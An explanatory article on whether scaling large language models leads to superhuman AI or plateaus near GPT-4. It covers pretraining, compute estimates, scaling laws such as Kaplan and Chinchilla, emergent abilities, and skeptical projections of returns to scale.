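# Scaling large language models toward superhuman AI, and the claim that capability stops near GPT-4

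## Language models, GPT-4 and the two claims in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since about 2020, developers have built ever larger LLMs, using more text and computing power, and the results have improved across a wide range of tasks. This practice is usually called scaling. People disagree about how far it can go. Some hold that intelligence is special to human minds and that LLMs would level off at about the ability of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Others hold that making current models larger is enough to produce AI that surpasses people at almost everything.

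These two claims could both be wrong, because AI could go far beyond GPT-4 and still need some new idea before it surpassed people in general. To work out which observations count against which claim, readers need to know something about how developers make a language model and what they enlarge when they scale one.

### Pretraining

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words consist of several. Most developers keep the details of their models secret, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models together with their data and code. The five larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest, which has to fit on a phone, has a vocabulary of 64,256 and so needs more tokens for the same text.

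Given the tokens so far, the network produces a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. Training compares those probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The measure of error is the loss, and for a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The right token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 250,624 tokens would have a loss of about 12.4. A lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero, because most sentences could reasonably continue in more than one way.

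The network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts it in that direction. This process is called pretraining. For the largest of the *K2-Horizon* models, the team ran 450,000 of these steps with about 34 million tokens per batch, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. The network learns grammar and chemistry from the text, without anyone entering them by hand, because predicting the next token of a chemistry text well requires some chemistry. The text is no longer all written by humans. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of this family's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that other models or programs generated them.

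Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters but sends each token through only some 23.6 billion of them, so its pretraining took roughly

$$6 \times (2.36\times10^{10}) \times (1.51\times10^{13}) \approx 2\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

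*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a larger model with 49 billion active parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. The same calculation gives about $10^{25}$ for this model.

Raw operations understate progress, because better algorithms reach the same loss with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. Each factor is uncertain, as they point out, so the product is even more uncertain.

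### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If a user enters a question, the model may answer it, or it may write more questions as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train the model further, in several stages.

One of these is reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. In GPT-4's time, the reward was usually based on people's judgments of the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It mostly taught models how to behave, such as answering the question, following instructions and refusing to help with a bomb. In recent models, much of the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

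The *K2-Horizon* team first continued next-token training on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, while extending the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Then it used RL to train five specialists, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to decline to answer). Each specialist acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the five into one model by combining their parameters, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked demonstrations. DeepSeek instead does fine-tuning first and RL second, then trains a single model to reproduce the outputs of all the specialists.

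Pretraining and RL complement each other, because RL can only reinforce successes that happen at least occasionally, and a better base model supplies more of them at the start. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has one of two invented debaters argue that a model that completes a hard task once in a hundred tries can learn from that one try, and soon succeed ten times, then ninety. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for programming, tested the link between pretraining and RL directly by giving a smaller model extra pretraining on code at three levels of compute and comparing how well it did after RL. The benefit of the extra pretraining remained after RL.

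After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, and the computation it uses to answer is called inference compute. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. So it can write out intermediate steps and build on them, much as a person uses scratch paper. RL has made models good at this, and many now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

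How much extra reasoning helps depends on the task. DeepSeek offers its model in a large and a small version, each with several levels of reasoning effort. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the small version, which has 13 billion active parameters to the large version's 49 billion, gets comparable results on reasoning problems when it has a larger budget of reasoning tokens, but it still does worse on tests of knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect, because extra reasoning steps can fix a derivation but can't supply a fact the model didn't learn in training.

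### What GPT-4 could and could not do

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. That day, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), in Fortune, reported that the model had top-level test scores but kept some of the limitations of earlier models. GPT-4 accepted text and images and produced text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes it as a transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, pretrained to predict the next token and then trained with RLHF. OpenAI did not disclose its size or training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute at about $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and marks the figure as low-precision.

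That was an enormous training run at the time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single data center could by then repeat it more than twenty times a month. GPT-4 also took more compute than the rough figures above for the two models of 2026, both of which are far more capable. The comparison is loose because those figures leave out RL and the compute used to make synthetic data. GPT-4's ability and its training compute are therefore different measures, and the dispute over a plateau is about ability.

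GPT-4's results on a set of exams written for people drew the most attention at the time. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for these exams. Where exam questions had appeared in the training data, it scored the exam with and without those questions and reported the lower score. OpenAI estimated the percentiles itself.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Percentile among human test-takers |
|---|---|---|
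| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 | 99th–100th |
| GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 | about 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 | about 90th |
| SAT Math | 700 of 800 | about 89th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 392 | below 5th |

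GPT-4's famous bar exam result is weaker than it looks. Martinez (2024) questioned both the percentile and the use of the exam as a proxy for being a good lawyer. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes the reanalysis, which used a more representative group of test-takers and placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as attorneys. On the written parts, it fell to the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys.

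GPT-4 also did poorly on some tests in the table. On the AMC 10, which has 25 questions with five choices each and gives six points for a correct answer, it scored 30, the average score for blind guessing. A blank sheet would have earned 37.5. On programming puzzles from the site Leetcode, it solved 31 of 41 easy ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. It did well on problems that needed only broad knowledge and a few steps of reasoning, but its performance fell quickly as the number of steps grew.

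The same is true of longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert needs, and its tasks are mostly software tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.9. An older set of tasks had given 5.4 minutes, so the exact figure is uncertain, but no estimate is close to an hour. GPT-4 could write 67% of the short functions in a standard programming test, but it solved only 1.7% of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software projects. Patel quoted the 1.7% figure at the end of 2023.

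OpenAI acknowledged other limits. GPT-4 made up facts, made simple reasoning errors, and could accept an obvious falsehood from a user. It had little information about events after September 2021. The standard version could process 8,192 tokens at once, perhaps a dozen pages. It did not learn from experience, so anything a user taught it in one conversation was gone in the next.

RLHF made GPT-4 usable, but the base model did as well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's capabilities came mainly from pretraining. OpenAI had also closely predicted the model's final loss by fitting a formula to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. In 2023, then, it was reasonable to think that capability came from pretraining and that AI's future depended on what more pretraining would do. The later models described above, with their long RL stages,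 fit that picture less well.

### The two claims

Stated exactly, the claims are these:

- **Plateau claim:** the general capability of AI levels off near that of GPT-4.
- **Scaling-alone claim:** enlarging current LLMs, without a new idea, can produce superhuman general AI, which means AI that surpasses the best human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks.

In the plateau claim, "levels off" describes a trend, so a single disappointing model doesn't establish it. The skeptic in Patel's dialogue made an early argument for a plateau from one model, Google's Gemini Ultra, which did about as well as GPT-4 on standard benchmarks despite using almost five times the compute, by the estimates of the time. The believer replied that Google's algorithms were probably behind OpenAI's. Epoch AI has since put the compute ratio at about 2.4, which makes the similar scores less surprising. The claim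 is also about "general" capability, so a model refutes it by beating GPT-4 by a wide margin at most things, not at just one.

Some people make the more modest claim that LLMs level off while other kinds of AI may not. Someone who holds this view should expect the scaling-alone claim to prove false, but has no reason to think that AI stops at GPT-4.

The idea that intelligence is special to human minds is a reason to expect a plateau, but it is separate from the claim that a plateau will occur. Someone could accept the idea and still be surprised if capability stopped at the level of one product from 2023, or reject it and expect a plateau for another reason, such as a shortage of text.

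The two claims can't both be true, at least if the plateau claim is about what is possible and not just what anyone will choose to pay for. They can easily both be false. AI might far surpass GPT-4 but stop at the level of a competent professional. Scaling might carry LLMs well past GPT-4 and then stall, so that reaching superhuman AI requires an invention nobody has made yet. Or LLMs might have stalled in 2023 and some other design might have taken over.

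Refuting one claim does not establish the other. If the models of 2026 can do things GPT-4 could not, the plateau claim is false, but this does not prove that further scaling leads to superhuman general AI. The scaling-alone claim is false if superhuman general AI requires an ability that scaling can never supply. That would not support the plateau claim, because the missing ability may be far above GPT-4's level.

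### "Only by scaling"

The sentence "superhuman AI will come only by scaling" causes much confusion because it can mean either of two claims, neither of which implies the other. One is that scaling is sufficient, so enlarging the models and adding nothing else will produce superhuman AI. The other is that scaling is necessary, so no approach will produce superhuman AI without it.

The scaling-alone claim is that scaling is enough to reach superhuman AI. The claim that no other route exists is harder to defend, because defending it requires ruling out every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of. Genewein and colleagues list four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: further scaling, a shift to a new paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. They add that several may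 operate at once. If a new paradigm produced superintelligence with small models, that would disprove the claim that no other route exists, but it would not show whether scaling is enough.

A weaker version is more plausible. Patel wrote that if scaling failed, the path to human-level AI would look "much longer and more intractable". This claim is about speed and difficulty, and it leaves other routes open. Every workable route may also need a great deal of computing power, in which case scale would be necessary in one sense but not sufficient.

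### Three readings of "scaling alone"

The scaling-alone claim depends heavily on what counts as scaling. People use the word for at least three different things.

| Reading | What may grow or change | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Parameters, text and compute in pretraining | Architecture, training methods, and everything after pretraining |
| Middle | Also the amount of RL and of inference compute | Architecture and training methods |
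| Wide | Also architecture and training methods, by gradual steps | The basic recipe: a large network, next-token pretraining, then RL |

If more pretraining alone is enough, the middle and wide readings are also true, but they could still be true if it isn't. An argument that is only about pretraining, such as the one from a shortage of text, therefore can't settle whether the wide reading is true.

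Real models show how much turns on this. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because, as Epoch AI explains, the company put its effort into post-training, the stages after pretraining. On the narrow reading the improvement from one to the other isn't scaling at all. On the middle reading a good part of it may be. (Epoch AI counts only the final training run here. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.)

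*DeepSeek-V4* is a fair test of the boundary between the middle and wide readings. DeepSeek replaced the standard attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others, with two compressed forms of it. In a context of a million tokens, the new model needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed. DeepSeek also changed the connections between layers and the algorithm that updates the parameters. These changes put the model outside the middle reading, but the wide reading still covers it because it is a transformer pretrained on next-token prediction.

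The wide reading needs a limit, because nothing could refute it if any improvement counted as a gradual step. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes that add up, and contrast these with breakthroughs like the transformer. That contrast suggests one workable test. A change is gradual if it achieves with less compute what the old recipe would have achieved with more, and a new idea if it supplies an ability that the old recipe would not have reached at any practical scale. By this test, DeepSeek's attention mechanism is gradual. Some cases will stay arguable, because nobody is going to run the old recipe with a thousand times the compute to find out.

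The meaning of "current" also depends on the date. In March 2023 nobody had shown in public that RL with automatic checks could teach an LLM to reason at length, and in December 2023 Patel's skeptic could still object that no one had used RL to raise a model's underlying abilities. By December 2026 this use of RL is a standard part of training LLMs. So someone who said in 2023 that scaling GPT-4 would be enough made a different claim from someone who says the same about today's models, and the first claim could be false even if the second is true.

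Forecasts that sound like support for scaling often use the wide reading. Patel put a 70% chance on scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware together leading to human-level AI by 2040, and the remaining 30% on LLMs and anything roughly like them failing. The 70% doesn't measure how likely more pretraining alone would be to produce human-level AI.

### What counts as superhuman

A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, so the bare word settles very little. Three standards are in use, and they lie far apart.

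- **Superhuman at one task:** the system beats the best people at that task.
- **Superhuman general AI:** it surpasses the best human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks. This is the standard in the scaling-alone claim.
- **Surpassing large organizations:** it outperforms large groups of experts working together, on virtually everything people do.

Human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) is less capable than superhuman general AI, but can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a capable person. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard, and they add that the first such system would be superhuman at many tasks, since today's models already are.

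For superintelligence, they choose the organizational standard. The system should reliably beat a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need at most a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising, and in the extreme a group could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. A system that outdid every individual expert without matching a whole research field would be superhuman general AI, but it would fall far short of this standard. People arguing about whether scaling leads to "superintelligence" may therefore mean different levels of capability without noticing.

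Three cases show what the definitions do.

Chess engines have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, and today no human player has a chance against them, but they meet the standard only for chess. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason. Chess engines bear on neither of the two claims, because they have no general capability that could level off and they aren't scaled-up LLMs. They do count against the broader idea that machines can't outdo people at anything that takes thought, which sometimes underlies the expectation of a plateau.

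An LLM might prove theorems that no mathematician has managed to prove, yet be unable to run an office because it loses track of who promised what and sends the same invoice twice. Such a model is plausible in 2026, since Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It would mainly be evidence against the plateau claim, because GPT-4 did no better than chance on a mathematics contest for schoolchildren. A defender of the claim might reply that mathematics is one more narrow domain, like chess. That reply would hold if the model had improved at nothing else, but it would be much harder to defend if the model had also improved greatly at programming and medicine.

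The theorem prover is weak evidence either way on the scaling-alone claim. It is not superhuman general AI, because it does office work badly and office work is part of "nearly all cognitive tasks". The trend across larger models would be more informative. If each larger model ran the office somewhat better, that would support the claim, and if several successively larger models handled the invoices no better, that would be evidence against it.

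The last case is a million copies of a system exactly as capable as one competent person. If it exists, the plateau claim is already false, since a competent person can do a day's work and GPT-4 could do only a few minutes of it. Whether it is superhuman depends on whether we judge each copy or the whole group. No single copy surpasses an expert at anything, but the copies can work in parallel without sleep and share what they learn exactly. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, which is also why they think it unlikely that AI would stop near human intelligence, at least if collectives count. A million copies still might not meet the organizational standard, because some problems can't be divided into a million parts, and adding copies won't necessarily solve a problem that none of them can understand.

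Running a million copies of a human-level system supports the scaling-alone claim only on the middle and wide readings, because more copies use more inference compute, which the narrow reading excludes. Even on those readings, it supports the claim only if scaling, rather than a new idea, produced the human-level system.

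## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

The belief that scale is enough began as an interpretation of AI's history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use more computing power win in the long run over methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs designed to use grandmasters' knowledge. A year later, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further in "The Scaling Hypothesis", an essay prompted by GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. Gwern proposed that a simple kind of network would keep gaining more general abilities as it grew, without anyone designing them in.

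People often cite scaling laws in support of the scaling hypothesis. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, to its size, training data and training compute. The scaling hypothesis is about what the model can do, so supporting it with a scaling law requires a further inference from loss to capability. Most of the disagreement is about that inference.

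### Larger models or more text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When the model had enough data and training, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8\times10^{13}.$$

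Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}\approx 0.95$, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Similar laws held for data and compute. The network's shape hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this recommendation. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

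This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was and skewed the result toward larger models. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used as much compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

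The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users may prefer to train one on more tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or about 640 counting only the parameters active for each token.

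The episode also shows that small experiments can easily mislead. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. When they tried 4 settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. A flat or erratic curve may therefore be caused by poor tuning rather than a limit of the models.

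### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one equation:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

- $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text, which means its inherent unpredictability.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for a finite model. Even a perfectly trained network with $N$ parameters only approximates the ideal predictor.
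- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for finite training, since the model learns from $D$ tokens in a limited number of steps.

The two penalties together are the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove. The published fit has $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

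If the model and the dataset both become ten times larger, compute rises a hundredfold, because it is roughly proportional to their product. The model penalty shrinks by a factor of $10^{-0.34}\approx0.46$, to 0.038, and the data penalty by $10^{-0.28}\approx0.52$, to 0.086. The reducible loss roughly halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and the total loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81.

Loss is a logarithm averaged over tokens, so a 6% fall for a hundred times the compute is a bigger change than it sounds. A drop of 0.12 per token means that the larger model gives a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 200,000 times higher than the smaller one does. The formula doesn't predict whether that makes the larger model much more useful.

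The constants needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colors in one of the published graphs and refitted the equation. They got $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.35$ and $\beta=0.37$, and found two faults in the original fit. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting algorithm had also stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. One clue was the published confidence intervals, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

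With the new constants, the same hundredfold step reduces the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.069. This is a cut of somewhat more than half, but from a smaller starting amount, because the estimated floor is higher. The correction also supports the practical advice. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, and the new ones imply about 20. The floor is much less certain. The two estimates of $E$ differ by 0.13, about as much as the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute, so neither reliably indicates how much further the loss can fall.

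### Diminishing returns and plateaus

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less than the one before. This differs from a plateau, where further input adds nothing. Each row in the table has ten times as many parameters and tokens as the row above, leaving aside whether that much text exists.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, published fit | Reducible loss, corrected fit |
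|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9\times10^{23}$ | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | $5.9\times10^{25}$ | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | $5.9\times10^{27}$ | 0.062 | 0.030 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | $5.9\times10^{29}$ | 0.032 | 0.013 |

Each step costs a hundred times as much compute as the one before and gains about half as much or less. GPT-4, at an estimated $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, falls between the first two rows, and nothing special happens to the curve there. If a developer always divides the compute well between size and data, the equation reduces to

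$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

with an exponent of about 0.15 on the published fit. A power law like this takes off the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss with every hundredfold increase, wherever one starts. The curve keeps flattening, but it has no stopping point near any particular model. For the loss to level off near GPT-4, the law would have to fail there.

Diminishing returns to compute are also compatible with steady progress over time, because compute has grown exponentially. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the hundredfold increase that halves the reducible loss takes two years. The reducible loss would keep halving every two years for as long as that growth lasts, which depends on chips, power and money.

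Kaplan and colleagues did predict a point where the trend would break. They recommended adding training text so slowly as compute grew that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss that much text allowed. The two curves crossed at about $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and $9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that transformer language models might reach their maximum performance around there, having extracted all the reliable information in the text. This is the closest the early scaling literature came to predicting where performance would plateau. But the prediction depended on the advice to add text slowly, which Hoffmann and colleagues overturned. GPT-4 used over 20 times the compute at the predicted crossing point, and its loss still landed on the curve that OpenAI had fitted to smaller runs.

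It is tempting to treat the floor $E$ as a ceiling on intelligence. It is only a limit on predicting text, where much of the uncertainty is about which of several good sentences a writer happened to choose. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes this precise by giving each task its own ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves:

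$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount of it that the input removes. For a formal proof or a fully specified program, the problem determines which answers are acceptable, so $R^*=1$ and the ceiling is perfect reliability. For a medical diagnosis, further tests can raise the ceiling. For a poem, the ceiling always stays below perfect reliability because readers differ about what is good.

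Benchmark scores fit this pattern loosely. In Majumdar's survey, the top models score almost perfectly on the mathematics tests where their results have bunched together, while scores on most writing tests have stalled well below the maximum. The theorem gives only the limit set by information, though, and a model could stall far below that limit for other reasons.

### From loss to ability

OpenAI made one of the few public attempts to forecast an ability as well as a loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the team registered predictions before training ended for GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. They used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

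$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where the average is over problems and $\alpha$ and $k$ are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the Chinchilla formula. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to plot, was very accurate. The others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group.

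This is good evidence that a loss law can extend to a useful skill, but OpenAI could only estimate pass rates for problems that every model in the series solved at least once, given enough tries. So the method can predict how a weak ability strengthens, but not whether a larger model will gain an ability that the small models lack completely. Some trends also reverse. Earlier models did worse as they grew on Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, but GPT-4 got almost all of it right.

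*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) catalogs "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training compute reached about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with $3\times10^{23}$ to $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP did much better.

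One explanation is that the test hides gradual progress. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 70% per token the figure is 3%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 97% it is 74%. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the general form. If the loss on each token $i$ of the correct answer falls as $c_iN^{-\alpha}$, then multiplying the token probabilities gives

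$$\text{pass rate} \approx \prod_i e^{-c_iN^{-\alpha}} = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad c=\sum_i c_i.$$

This stays near zero, rises steeply and then levels off near one when plotted against the logarithm of model size, even though the loss does not change suddenly. A longer answer has a larger $c$, so the rise occurs at a larger model size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that effects of this kind account for many of the reported jumps. They wrote in their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), that emergent abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics". They replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

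This probably isn't the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues had noticed that the loss on correct answers improves while accuracy is still at chance, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, with two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct choice. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss dropped below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the debate, adds that training runs that differ only in their random starting points can split into two groups, which would make an average look smoother than any single run.

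Who is right about what happens inside the model matters less for forecasting than one might think. A person who needs a sum done needs every digit to be correct. The smooth curve may show that an ability is coming if someone knows the right measure in advance, but that measure is hard to identify for a complicated task.

Flat performance over a range of model sizes does not prove that scale can't help, even when the architecture offers a plausible explanation. In the Word in Context test, for example, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be to blame. Chinchilla failed too. Then Google's PaLM, with the same basic design and about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, scored well above chance. This is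 only one case, though, and Wei and colleagues counted dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed the loss predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse, or jumped. Small changes in setup also mattered. A test of common-sense questions had an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that offered a different number of answer choices. The 39% includes only tasks that fit a simple curve, so a task on which models suddenly become much better counts among the failures.

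Models with lower loss still seem to be more capable. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. That would let an engineer compare two designs by their loss, but not predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached. In early 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

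*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) allows the scaling curve to bend by joining several power laws end to end, with smooth or sharp breaks between them, and reports accurate extrapolation on many tasks. But with enough segments, such a curve can fit any smooth function, so a good fit to past data proves little by itself. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats these extrapolations as inherently uncertain and criticizes methods that give a single best guess. A break beyond the largest model tested may not show up in the data. Such a break could slow improvement or speed it up, so a flat stretch might be followed by rapid improvement.

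### Skeptical readings of the curves

In *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) used OpenAI's HumanEval curve to estimate how scores would rise with training cost. Assuming GPT-4 cost \$100 million to train, he estimated that a \$10 million model would solve about 64% of the problems, a \$100 million model 74%, a \$1 billion model about 80%, and a \$1 trillion model only 91%. Lohn concluded that returns to scale diminish sharply and that research into better methods might be a better use of the money.

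This is a fair projection of what scale alone would achieve, but, as Lohn pointed out, it was already out of date as a guide to what models would score when it appeared. A system that adapted GPT-4 for programming had already reached 94.4%, a score that would have cost over a quadrillion dollars to reach by scaling alone. Newer models also passed the score projected to cost a trillion dollars, without a training run that cost anything close to that. Anthropic reported 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The comparison is loose, because Lohn's curve covers only 23 problems of one difficulty level, while these scores are for all of HumanEval, on which GPT-4 itself got 67%. HumanEval's problems have also been public since 2021, so some of them may be in the models' training data.

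The gap between projection and result supports Lohn's point about ingenuity, and it is evidence against using the cost of pure scaling to estimate the cost of progress. It doesn't show that scaling had stopped working.

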